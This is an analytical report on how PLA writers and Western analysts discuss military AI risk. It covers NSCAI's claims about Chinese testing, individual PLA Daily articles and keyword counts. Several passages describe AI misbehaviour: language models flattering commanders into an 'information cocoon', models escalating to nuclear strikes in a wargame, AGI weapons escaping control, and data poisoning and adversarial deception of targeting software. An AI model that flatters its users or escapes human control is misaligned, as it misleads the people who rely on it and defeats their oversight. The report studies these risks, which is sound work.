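# Chinese Military Writings on AI Reliability, Control and Battlefield Risk

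## The claim about China and the writings that test it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is building artificial intelligence into its weapons, command systems and logistics. Chinese officers, military academics and defence engineers debate this effort in print, mostly in Chinese. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, puts their output at thousands of media commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles. Much of this writing is hopeful, but a good deal of it expresses worry that AI weapons may misinterpret sensor data, fail in bad conditions, be deceived by an enemy or escape their operators' control.

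The worries bear on a common assumption in American debate about military AI, that China will accept less assurance than the United States does. Assurance is the evidence, from testing and analysis, that a system will work as intended in the conditions of its use. Some go on to conclude that the United States cannot risk heavy testing either, because the slower army loses. That is a separate claim, and the American commission that gave the assumption about China its best-known wording did not make it.

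### Where the claim comes from

The wording dates from March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) sent its final report to Congress. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt led the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, the Times Free Press reported. In the chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners judged on page 95 that there is "little evidence that U.S. competitors have equivalent rigorous procedures" for designing such weapons responsibly and using them lawfully. Five pages later, they wrote that Russia and China are "likely to field AI-enabled systems that have undergone less ..." than comparable American systems. TEVV is the Pentagon's abbreviation for test and evaluation, verification and validation, the trials and checks an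 army uses to decide whether equipment is fit to issue to units.

One reason the commissioners gave was that Russia and China had published nothing like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and that their processes were "secret, if they exist at all". The directive, public since 2012, requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before fielding, and requires more testing if the weapon's operating state changes. The commissioners also cited the two countries' conduct. Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria. China was pursuing autonomy across many systems and exporting armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its maker, Ziyan, advertises as able to carry out autonomous lethal strikes.

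This evidence is thin for China in particular. The only under-tested weapons in the commissioners' account are Russian. The Chinese example is a sales claim about a drone's autonomy, which doesn't show how many trials the drone went through. The missing directive is also weak evidence, because the PLA keeps quiet about much that plainly exists. It has made AI a central aim of its modernization, yet, as Bresnick points out, it has released no official guidance on its concepts for fighting with AI. One would expect it to say nothing about its testing rules whether they were strict, loose or nonexistent.

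The commissioners disagreed with the second proposition. They recommended that the United States continue rigorous testing and use talks with Moscow and Beijing to warn that unsafe systems could start or widen a war by accident. But their work already contains the reasoning that others later used against caution. In the commission's interim report of November 2019, whose urgency Breaking Defense (2019) emphasized, the members argued that debates over ethics and human control must not "paralyze AI development", and appealed to "the choices being made by our strategic competitors". In the final report they opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because Russian and Chinese commitments would probably be "empty ones". Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* summarizes their fear that the treaty would deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons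 and leave their adversaries unaffected. The same reasoning, applied to testing instead of a treaty, leads to the second proposition.

The idea predates the commission's report. In fiscal year 2017 the US Air Force commissioned a study in which RAND examined, among other things, whether ethical or cultural limits on military AI left China, Russia or the United States with weaknesses that others could exploit. Bresnick cites a former Pentagon software chief who told the *Financial Times* in October 2021 that the United States had already lost the AI fight to China, and technology leaders who warned in *Time* in July 2023 that it was falling behind. Neither complaint is specifically about assurance. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy is the place to check whether official policy has since moved from claiming that China tests less to concluding that the United States must also test less.

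A careful advocate of the claim would argue as follows. Battles may come to depend on how well each side's AI performs, and the commissioners themselves expected this to push states toward fielding untested systems and systems that react too fast for people to supervise. Beijing has a special reason to give in to this pressure because it sees AI as a way to get ahead of a stronger rival. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. An army with that motive, and with no press or legislature to make a scandal of accidents, could field a mediocre system early and improve it in use while its opponent was still testing a better one.

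The argument's weak point is its assumption that skipping tests makes an army more capable. A drone that strikes the wrong truck wastes a munition and gives away its position, and if the truck was friendly, it also harms its own side. An army that skips testing saves time but gains little if the tests would mostly have found faults that show up in battle anyway. The argument is more plausible when testing mostly produces paperwork, but those who make it rarely specify which kind of testing they mean.

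It also matters whether the claim concerns Chinese beliefs or Chinese conduct. Some American experts have suggested that Chinese theorists overlook the vulnerabilities of AI and overrate what it can do. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, starts from that suggestion. Takagi read a year of military theory in the PLA's newspaper and found the writers well aware of the dangers but still committed to AI. Bresnick likewise presents the misgivings of Chinese experts as contrary to "some U.S. discussions of China's views". His note for that phrase cites page 95 of the NSCAI report, which discusses procedures and does not assert that Chinese experts are unworried. An army with many worried experts can still test its AI badly, so articles by Chinese officers can directly refute a claim about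 beliefs but count against a claim about conduct only with further argument.

### Intelligentization

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping phases: mechanization (机械化), informatization (信息化) and intelligentization (智能化). Mechanization means engines and armour. Informatization means using information technology for command, precision strike and operations in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization means building AI into all of these. According to analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington, PLA theorists link the first phase to the lessons of the Second World War and the second to American operations in the 1991 Gulf War. The theorists expect the third to depend on a "cognitive space", in which the side that best combines human creativity with machine calculation makes the better decisions.

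Takagi and Bresnick disagree about when "intelligentization" entered the highest level of party language. Takagi writes that Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, used the word three times in his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, and that the concept was missing from his report to the 19th in 2017. Bresnick writes that Xi called on the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization. Bresnick is right. The military section of Xinhua's bilingual text, *党的十九大报告* ("Report to the 19th Party Congress", 2017), has the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, literally "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The official translators wrote "speed up development of intelligent military", and in the same section they translated informatization as "IT application". A reader who searched the English for either term would find neither, which may explain the mistake.

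China's leadership ordered intelligentization in 2017, five years before the 2022 congress, and much of the worried writing came after that order. In 2017 Xi also told the PLA to basically complete mechanization and make major progress in informatization by 2020, so the leadership ordered the third phase, intelligentization, before the first, mechanization, was finished. The five-year plan of 2021 directed the military to pursue all three together. The definitions have stayed loose, and Bresnick thinks this is deliberate.

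Phrases from party congress reports pass quickly into the military press. After Xi's call in 2022 to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces", the navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, ran a series explaining the idea to its personnel. One article from the series, since translated into English as *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su 2024), sets out the advantages of such forces. Officers who write such articles are explaining the official line, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of what they privately believe. An officer who dwells on what may go wrong has less support from that line, which is a reason to give each warning a little more weight than each article of praise.

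### Who writes, and how freely

The most official outlet is *PLA Daily* (*Jiefangjun Bao*), the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Takagi describes it as authoritative and counts about 370 articles on military theory in 2023, most of them published in batches on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Individual articles carry less authority than the paper itself. Essays on the theory pages are signed and have been approved by editors who answer to the Commission, so they show what an officer can safely argue, but they are not orders and procurement offices don't have to act on them.

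The PLA also has its own research and teaching institutions. The Academy of Military Sciences is its leading research institute, and in the reforms that began in 2015 the leadership told it to combine new technology with new operational concepts. The National Defense University in Beijing educates senior officers, and its textbooks are a fair guide to what those officers learn. The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, trains technical officers and does engineering research. Its staff know the technology best of the three, and they publish heavily. The university was the most common affiliation in the 59 articles on obstacles to military AI that Bresnick studied most closely, with 14 entries against 6 for the next.

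Many of the other authors are not in the armed forces. Of the 59 articles, PLA affiliates wrote 20, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The remaining 11 came from ministries or unconnected companies, or gave no affiliation. The industry authors work at places such as a data-link laboratory of the state electronics group CETC and the Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering. They can describe a technical fault exactly, but they may also want money to fix it. The vice chairman of a sensor-industry alliance, for example, wrote that Chinese sensors lag well behind the best foreign ones, then asked for an industrial policy that would fund the companies making sensor materials. His facts may be sound, but they also support his request for funding. Civilian academics have less to gain financially but usually have less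 access, and some of them are about as far removed from the PLA as a foreign reader.

CSBA's analysts call the writings on intelligentized war "not authoritative" but note that they have converged on a few themes. Bresnick does not claim that the writers he studies influence the PLA. He adds that even those serving in the military may not know about its newest systems, and that those who do would be unlikely to discuss them publicly.

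Censorship affects this literature in at least two ways. Censors can remove articles or whole publications, which skews what remains toward acceptable views. Authors also censor themselves, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. To account for self-censorship, Bresnick reads recommendations as veiled criticism. For example, if an author urges the PLA to build standard test datasets for AI-guided missiles, Bresnick infers that it lacks them. This method is sensible, but some recommendations are only recommendations, and treating them all as criticism would suggest more problems than the authors meant to report. The open literature probably understates specific Chinese faults and discusses the general defects of AI more freely, since those don't embarrass Chinese officials.

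The journal articles are probably not meant for foreign readers, since specialists write them in Chinese for other specialists, who would notice a false account of the technology. That suspicion is more plausible for *PLA Daily*, which foreign governments read closely.

### What can go wrong with one drone

Several terms in this debate sound alike but name different defects. For example, a drone whose image-recognition software has learned to pick out missile launchers might classify a civilian lorry as one.

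Reliability is how consistently the drone does its task in stated conditions. If the specification is for clear daylight over open ground, and the software misidentifies 1 lorry in 500 in those conditions, that error rate is a measure of its reliability. Robustness is how well the drone still does its task when conditions change or an enemy interferes. The same software might misidentify 1 lorry in 10 in snow, or when the enemy has laid a painted net over a trailer. A net designed to exploit the model's weaknesses would be an adversarial example, meaning an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. If the enemy had instead slipped mislabelled pictures into the training set months earlier, that would be data poisoning.

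Controllability is whether the operator can see that the drone has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, overrule it and call it back, even when the enemy is jamming the radio link. Explainability is how far anyone can find out why the software answered "launcher". It may have responded to the shape of the load, or to a line of trees like those behind most of the launchers in its training pictures. Unless the engineers know which, they cannot tell whether the error was a fluke or will recur on roads with trees.

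A drone can have any of these properties without the others. An unreliable drone that often misidentifies targets is still controllable if it has a dependable abort switch, and a reliable one that almost never errs is uncontrollable if nobody can recall it after launch. Keeping people in the loop can fix some defects, but others require better data or trials against an opponent who is trying to trick the system. An author who calls for human control is therefore not necessarily calling for more testing, though English summaries tend to describe both as caution.

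Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, notes that definitions of autonomy vary greatly and that a weapon can be autonomous without any machine learning. NSCAI's commissioners traced autonomous functions in American weapons back more than eight decades. The concerns in the Chinese literature are mostly about machine-learning software, whose mistakes are harder to foresee than those of a fuse or a homing torpedo. Proof that China exports an "autonomous" drone does not show that it exports that kind of software.

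### From an article to a weapon in service

Inferring Chinese practice from Chinese writings depends on three conditions. First, the writers must really be worried. Second, their worry, or the same worry among people with more power, must shape contract specifications, the rules for acceptance trials and the standards suppliers have to meet. Third, these requirements must govern what the army issues to its units.

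The painted net shows how a worry can fail to lead to careful fielding. An instructor at a naval academy writes that cheap camouflage defeats target recognition. If a procurement office then requires suppliers to show that their software works on camouflaged vehicles, and sets a pass mark, the worry has become a requirement. If the army sends back a drone that misses the mark, the requirement has governed fielding. But the office may never have read the instructor, or may respond by buying more training images without changing the trials. The army may field a failed drone anyway because an exercise is due, or a drone may pass on an easy range and meet harder camouflage in war. Even if worries became requirements two times in three, requirements governed fielding two times in three, and the two were independent, worry would lead to careful fielding in only four cases out of nine.

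Each step needs different evidence. Articles and surveys of articles bear on the first, and tenders, technical standards and testing regulations bear on the second. The third requires the weapons themselves and reports of how troops use them, which are the hardest to obtain from outside. The PLA could also field weapons carefully without this chain of steps. Armies test equipment because commanders dislike weapons that fail, so the PLA might run strict trials even if nobody in it had published doubts. A break in the chain would therefore leave the American claim unproven as well.

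Finally, the claim that China is "less rigorous than the United States" also depends on American practice, which can change. If the Pentagon lowered its testing standard, a Chinese practice that fell short of American testing in 2021 could later match it without any change in China.

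## Warnings in individual PLA Daily articles

Chinese officers who worry about military AI have different concerns, and their remedies place very different demands on the people who buy and issue equipment. Five articles show the range. Four appeared in *PLA Daily* between December 2024 and June 2026, and the fifth, translated into English in April 2024, came from the navy's newspaper. They cannot represent a newspaper that prints hundreds of articles on military theory a year. Foreign reporters and translators also brought most of the five to notice, and reporters are more likely to pick up a warning than an essay praising drones.

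### How much a machine can decide

Zhang's (2024) essay, *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, and the *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024 both concern how much of a commander's work a machine can take over. Zhang's essay appeared in *People's Navy* (*Renmin Haijun*), in the same series as Zhao and Su. The China Maritime Studies Institute, a research centre at the US Naval War College, published the English version with a notice that gives no rank or post for Zhang.

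Zhang tells readers to oppose two errors, contempt for military AI and the belief that it is omnipotent. Zhang argues that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, which is still "the politics of bloodshed". Zhang expects mixed formations of people and machines, and unmanned swarms, to become the main way of fighting. The dangers Zhang names here are political. AI may lower the threshold for going to war, make war harder to recognise and widen the range of actors who wage it. As a remedy, Zhang says that war must serve politics and that officers, soldiers and ordinary people still decide its outcome.

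Zhang's article gives sailors a sober account of AI's limits, but in one sentence Zhang predicts that networks of weapons with a weak centre, or none, will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", and presents this as a trend without objecting to it. The companion article by Zhao and Su, in the same series, goes further. Christopher Sharman, the institute's director, summarizes it as praising unmanned systems for "eliminating the need for command and control".

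*China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes a *PLA Daily* article but does not identify its author or the author's post. The writer argues that AI lacks self-awareness and cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. In the writer's view, AI works within boundaries that its algorithms fix in advance, so its responses often lack originality, while a commander can react to a surprise and exploit an enemy's weakness. The writer also calls AI a black box, meaning that people cannot see how it reached an output, and says this produces errors that someone has to guard against. The writer therefore proposes that "humans plan and AI executes", with machines analysing data and suggesting actions and commanders making the final decision.

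Under the slogan, humans plan and AI executes, whereas under the detailed proposal AI analyses the data and suggests actions before humans decide. Neither arrangement deals with the drone that mistakes a lorry for a launcher. That error happens during execution, which the slogan assigns to the machine, so a commander who approved the plan an hour earlier has no chance to catch it. The article's example is missile defence, where even advanced systems typically rely on a human operator for the final decision, to ensure accountability. An operator with a few seconds to decide can take responsibility for a launch, but only trials would show whether the same operator can recognise a false track in that time.

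Some of this confidence in people comes from doctrine. Mao wrote in 1938 that weapons matter in war but that people decide it, and Zhang's language about officers, soldiers and masses comes from the same tradition. An officer can claim that AI will never replace commanders without having seen any test results. Publishing the opposite would be hard, though Zhao and Su came close. The claim is therefore weaker evidence of technical caution than it seems in translation. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls it a promise that the newspaper has been making for years and may no longer be able to keep.

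### Weapons that escape their owners

The warning from the most senior writer concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be more capable than any system the PLA now has. On 21 January 2025 *PLA Daily* published the full-page article "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so he knows from experience how far software can model a war.

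AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the paper's editors describe as intelligence on a par with that of humans. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind a factory might install. Rong and Hu write out the Chinese term once and then use "AGI", which suggests they mean human-level intelligence.

Rong and Hu disagree with scholars who expect AGI to make war rarer by reducing the miscalculations that often start wars. They grant that AGI may make fewer mistakes than people do, but warn that commanders who trust its predictions may become overconfident and gamble. Its opacity and the lack of experience in using it would also add an "artificial intelligence fog" to the ordinary uncertainty of battle. They also think AGI favours the attacker. If so, the best defence is to strike first, and each side has new reason to fear the other.

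Rong and Hu also argue that AGI is easy to build into weapons and spreads more readily than nuclear, biological or chemical technology. Since countries differ in technical level, they think it very likely that someone will send immature AGI weapons into battle. This bears directly on the American claim about testing, because the NSCAI commissioners expected much the same. As an example of the danger, Rong and Hu cite small and medium-sized countries that have been buying drones in large numbers. They do not say whether the PLA might also field immature weapons.

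The article describes a dilemma over whether an army should give artificial general intelligence the authority to fire. Refusing would make the army's weapons a much weaker deterrent, but agreeing would let machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. The article mentions a wargaming experiment, which it credits to Cornell University, in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said that he knows of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. The article concludes that AI must stay under human control and that people must "align" it with human values, but it does not explain how engineers could achieve either.

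Strikingly, a general admits in the Central Military Commission's own newspaper that control may fail. But the article names no Chinese weapon, cites mostly foreign authorities, and discusses future systems, which makes the subject much safer to write about than a fault in a missile now in service. It closes with advice to embrace and study AGI, strengthen oversight, and prepare for an enemy who uses it in a surprise attack. In the editor's afterword, Ye Chaoyang added that nobody can halt technological development and that those who see its potential clearly will be better placed to win.

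On 10 July 2025 *PLA Daily* published an analysis of military humanoid robots signed by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang. The newspaper did not give their affiliations, according to Dang's *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*. The three wrote that large-scale, routine use of such robots could lead to indiscriminate killing and accidental deaths, which would bring legal charges and moral condemnation. They argued that the robots "clearly violate" the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being, and called on the military to carry out "ethical and legal research".

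An objection to humanoid robots based on Asimov's law applies equally to armed drones. The law also doesn't help identify why a humanoid killed the wrong person. Its software may have misread a raised arm, it may have lost its radio link, or its operator may have ordered the killing, and each problem needs a different fix.

Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025) presented the call for research as China's demand for an urgent review. The call came from three writers whose job titles the newspaper left out. The change from "research" to "review" is just as important, because a review can stop a weapon from entering service, while scholars can do research alongside production.

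*PLA Daily* contributors called for ethical research on humanoid robots in July 2025, but the newspaper has also promoted the machines. One of its commentaries, "What are the combat advantages of humanoid robots?", said they could "combine tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence", according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’*. In August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games ended in China, the newspaper urged researchers to move advanced technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds for robotic "combatants", Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters.

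### How a flattering model misleads a staff

The warning that explains most fully how harm could occur concerns software the PLA is already bringing into its headquarters. On 9 June 2026 *PLA Daily* published an article on AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when the facts contradict it. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the writer called it a "severe threat" and considered it far more dangerous in military use than in daily life. The longest summary in a European language, AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, credits the article to the newspaper without naming an author.

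The *PLA Daily* writer blames models' tendency to agree with users on training mechanisms and the loop of human feedback. Developers commonly improve a language model by asking people to rate its answers and then adjusting it toward the highly rated ones. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model learns to agree. Sputnik Arabic (2026), which summarized Liu's report, adds that such systems learn from the information their users supply, which can strengthen prejudices the users already hold.

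As an invented example, suppose a brigade commander believes the enemy will cross a river by its northern bridge. The staff ask a model for an intelligence assessment in a question that reveals this belief. The answer focuses on reports of vehicles near the northern bridge and barely mentions bridging equipment seen further south. The *PLA Daily* article calls the result an "information cocoon". Each answer narrows what the staff see, which makes the commander's belief look better founded.

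The staff then ask for courses of action. According to the writer, a sycophantic model will skew its assessment toward the choice the user has already made and ignore the alternatives, so the commander's original hunch comes back looking like advice. The model has agreed with the staff for weeks and they have come to trust it, so they review fewer of its outputs and miss errors and misleading information. Over time the commander's independent judgement and resolve weaken, an effect the writer likens to a cognitive weapon that brings a "soft death". The brigade puts its reserves at the wrong bridge. The writer lists tactical and strategic miscalculation, losses and collateral damage as the outcomes.

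The article places generative AI in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming all at once. If intelligence officers, planners and wargamers all use models with the same habit, the commander hears the same answer three times and may take it for three independent confirmations. This could happen without an enemy, despite the comparison with a weapon, but an enemy who knew of the habit could exploit it. A feint at the northern bridge would be unusually convincing to a staff whose software was already searching for evidence of an attack there.

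The article proposes more concrete remedies than any of the others. In AGC Communication News's summary, military models should put factual accuracy, objectivity and explainability first, and should undergo tests of factual reliability under pressure and "anti-sycophancy" training before deployment. Systems supporting command decisions or intelligence would have to present their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions, alternative scenarios, a risk assessment and evidence that staff can verify. Checks between several models, wargames against an opponent and human oversight would become standard procedure. Sputnik Arabic also mentions training personnel to treat a model's output critically.

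The rule about contrary evidence is probably the most useful of these because it acts directly on the cocoon, and a staff officer can see at once if that part of the answer is empty or weak. Cross-checking between models is weaker protection. If all the models were trained on the ratings of people who like agreement, they may agree with the commander and with one another. Human oversight has a deeper problem because, by the article's own account, sycophancy wears down the overseer first. Eighteen months earlier, a contributor to the same newspaper had presented the commander's final decision as the safeguard against black-box errors. The June 2026 article describes how the black box could disable that safeguard, yet in Sputnik's summary it still ends by leaving the final decision to people.

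Western researchers have described the same defect. Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) examines sycophancy in the AI that armies use for targeting and planning. The Asser Institute, where Kwik works, summarises his remedies as better design and better training, which overlap with much of the *PLA Daily* list. It also notes that the Dutch army is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT, for operators to use in wartime.

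### Criticism aimed at the United States

Some warnings about military AI in the Chinese press are not advice to the PLA. In February 2025, Google removed a ban on weapons work from its AI principles. The PLA's newspaper then warned of the dangers, according to MLex's *China's military warns of risks following Google's AI policy shift*. That warning concerned an American company's conduct, so it is not evidence that anyone in Beijing wants stricter trials of Chinese systems.

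The defence ministry has used similar language. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked its spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, about American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of AI, and about American use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In his remarks, published in Chinese and English as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* (2026), Jiang objected to the excessive influence of AI on decisions in war and to 让算法掌控人的生杀大权 (letting algorithms hold the power of life and death over people).

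About six weeks later, a *PLA Daily* commentary drew a different lesson from the war with Iran, calling it "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to embrace AI to gain the advantage in future wars. A South China Morning Post headline, which Loosley (2026) circulated to a mailing list in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*, summarized the lesson as the "strategic value" of AI for China's military. The two positions are compatible, since a government can condemn how another state uses a weapon and still want the weapon. But Jiang's remarks alone would give a very misleading picture of what the PLA was telling its own officers.

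A practical way to sort such texts is by who would have to act on the remedy. The June 2026 writer wants models to list evidence against their own conclusions, which would be a job for Chinese developers and staff officers. Jiang objects to algorithms with power over life and death, and the remedy is for the United States to show restraint. Some articles are harder to place. Rong and Hu cite a foreign experiment in which models launched nuclear attacks, but they use it to raise a problem that any army would face, including their own.

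Advice addressed to the PLA is better evidence than criticism of American systems, because Chinese institutions would have to spend money or effort to follow it. The criticism shows at most that the ministry and the editors understand the argument for human control and think that foreign audiences find it persuasive.

### Caution without delay

None of the five articles argues against adopting military AI. Zhang wants the navy to "seize the opportunity" and "win the initiative". The December 2024 writer wants AI to augment commanders. Rong and Hu say the PLA must treat AGI as a priority in future operations, and the June 2026 writer wants better models and better-trained users.

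Only the June 2026 article, on sycophancy, includes a demand for a test. AGC Communication News's summary of the article gives no pass mark, no body to run the test and no consequence for a model that fails. These details would be easy to add. To test a model "under pressure", an examiner could reject a correct answer several times, perhaps while claiming senior rank, and record whether the model changes it. A contract could then require the model to keep its correct answer in, for example, 95 of 100 cases. That figure is invented, and a newspaper essay would leave such details out, but a procurement office would need them.

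The same article again comes closest to demanding a delay, since a model that must pass a test before deployment cannot be deployed until it passes. Yuan, Ma and Yue want ethical and legal research on humanoid robots, but that can be done while factories keep building them. The December 2024 article relies on the commander's decision, and Rong and Hu rely on oversight.

This preference for human judgement makes sense for an army in a hurry, because requiring an officer to approve each output doesn't lengthen development. The PLA could issue software with a known error rate on the day it arrived and rely on its officers to catch the errors, whereas requiring a minimum test score could send the software back to its maker for months. An American who expects China to test less could therefore accept everything these writers say about human judgement without changing that prediction. Confidence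 in the commander can even become a reason to skip the trials.

The demand for pressure tests is different because the tests would take time. It is the clearest sign of a Chinese military writer thinking about assurance, but it also hints that some assurance was still missing in June 2026. If recommendations are veiled criticism, as Bresnick reads them, a call to test models for sycophancy before deployment implies that the PLA does not yet do so, or not everywhere. The inference is weak here because researchers in any country began to measure sycophancy only in the last few years.

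## Counts of themes across PLA Daily

Five articles are too few to show whether warnings about military AI are routine or rare in *PLA Daily*. Two researchers have examined the newspaper in bulk. Takagi read one year of its theory articles, so he can report what the writers argued, but his numbers are small. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched eight and a half years of the whole paper for keywords. Lim's numbers are large, but a keyword search cannot confirm the meaning of every article it counts.

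### A year of theory articles

Takagi chose 2023 because it followed the 2022 party congress. Of the roughly 370 theory articles, 132 (36%) referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Takagi sorted many of these by the job the writers had in mind for AI:

- military decision-making, 40 articles
- unmanned weapons, 27
- "cognitive domain operations", which aim to change what an enemy's people think and feel, 14
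- situational awareness, meaning the commander's picture of the battlefield, 10

The counts for the four groups add up to 91, so at least 41 of the 132 articles fall outside them. Some of these articles discussed training, logistics or weapons development.

The writers on decision-making disagreed about how much AI would take over. Some held that current AI cannot replace people and should help them draft, simulate and improve plans. Others expected its role to grow in stages. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in the past. Later, the model would turn the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, fire plans and whole operational plans. Eventually, AI would be used at every stage from planning to combat and would dominate battlefield decisions. As evidence that AI might surpass most commanders, they cited its exam results, such as beating 90% of candidates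 on the American bar exam.

Takagi lists several dangers. Operators may lose control of unmanned weapons, and bias in the training data, whether accidental or planted, may make a system malfunction. A weapon may strike first when nobody intended to start a war. Operations may move faster than politicians can decide, so that a crisis escalates into war. Fighting may become more frequent and breach the law and ethics of war. Contributors who discussed language models added that the models cannot recognise their own errors and that they give random answers on military subjects missing from their training data. One writer came close to discussing assurance by insisting that makers prevent flaws in design and manufacture.

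Takagi gives a number for each use of AI, but for warnings about its dangers he writes only "many" or "some". A reader cannot tell whether 10 of the 132 articles contained a warning or 100 did, or whether the writers on decision-making worried more than the writers on drones. His conclusion that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers therefore depends on the range of dangers mentioned, and a few thorough articles could account for all of them. That range is enough to refute the claim that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much attention the theorists give those weaknesses.

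According to Takagi, the PLA is going ahead anyway because its writers expect AI to create new forms of war. They grant that today's AI is a set of parameters with no understanding of causes, but they think that enough data and a complex enough model may produce abilities that nobody designed, and they take ChatGPT as evidence. They also believe that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them, so waiting for the technology to mature would let someone else design the next war. They expect some present problems to become irrelevant, as London's serious manure problem did when motor cars replaced the roughly 300,000 horses that worked there early in the twentieth century.

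The comparison to horses fits these faults poorly. Cars solved the manure problem because they don't produce manure, but AI itself misreads sensor data, so a war with more AI would have more of these errors unless engineers fixed the fault first. A writer who expects today's defects to become irrelevant also has little reason to ask for trials that would measure them.

Takagi is wary of the optimism. He cites Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist of the 1920s who thought that bombers alone could break an enemy's will, and notes that no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. But he also points out that Germany developed its ideas for armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still immature, and used them to defeat a French army that had more and better tanks. The German case shows that an army can commit to a new form of war long before it fields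 the equipment, so the PLA's enthusiasm in print doesn't by itself mean that it will rush to field the equipment.

### How much of the rise is growth in coverage

Lim collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control. He searched the full text for Chinese terms, then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify themes. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if the writer explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. He counted an article as AI-related if it mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems at all. The table gives his counts and the shares calculated from them.

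| Theme | Articles in 2018 | Articles in 2025 | Growth | Share of AI-related articles, 2018 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times | |
| Commander has final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times | 4.7% and 6.1% |
| AI linked to data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times | 0.9% and 3.1% |

Most of the rise in articles on the commander's authority comes from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. If their share had stayed at its 2018 level, the newspaper would have carried about 117 of them in 2025. Growth in coverage therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 extra articles, and a change of emphasis accounts for the other 36. That change is fragile, since 14 more such articles in 2018 would have made the two shares equal. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years. Relative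 to that narrower group, the 3.4-fold rise in articles on the commander's authority shows hardly any change in emphasis.

Lim writes that the more PLA Daily covers intelligent warfare, the more often it insists that a human make the final decision. The number of such statements did rise, but their rate relative to that coverage was nearly constant. The steady rate is still informative because it shows that the editors did not let the message fade as enthusiasm for AI grew.

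The articles on data show a real change in emphasis. Over the whole period, about 340 articles link AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance, and 71 of them appeared in the first half of 2026. Some contributors warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. Others described a trap of "high score, low ability", in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in evaluation and badly elsewhere. This warning gives readers reason to distrust evidence such as the bar exam results that impressed some contributors in 2023. Engineers discuss the same faults in more detail in technical journals.

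These 340 articles are more relevant to testing than the larger number about commanders, because a contributor's worry that a model passed tests on too narrow a set of examples is a concern about assurance.

### What keywords catch and miss

Lim sorted no articles by hand and used no automated classifier. He says his numbers show how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways and are not a close interpretation of each article. He offers the counts to anyone who wants to reproduce them, but his essay gives no error rate. An article explaining American policy on keeping a "human in the loop" might use the same phrases as one advising the PLA, so the counts could mix advice with foreign news.

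Ambiguous terms also make themes harder to count. Chinese authors often write 大模型 (large model) where an English author would name a specific type of system, and not every large model is generative. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, the commercial intelligence firm Recorded Future therefore counted a reference as generative AI only when other information confirmed it. The study found only a handful of *PLA Daily* articles that directly discuss what generative AI means for intelligence work.

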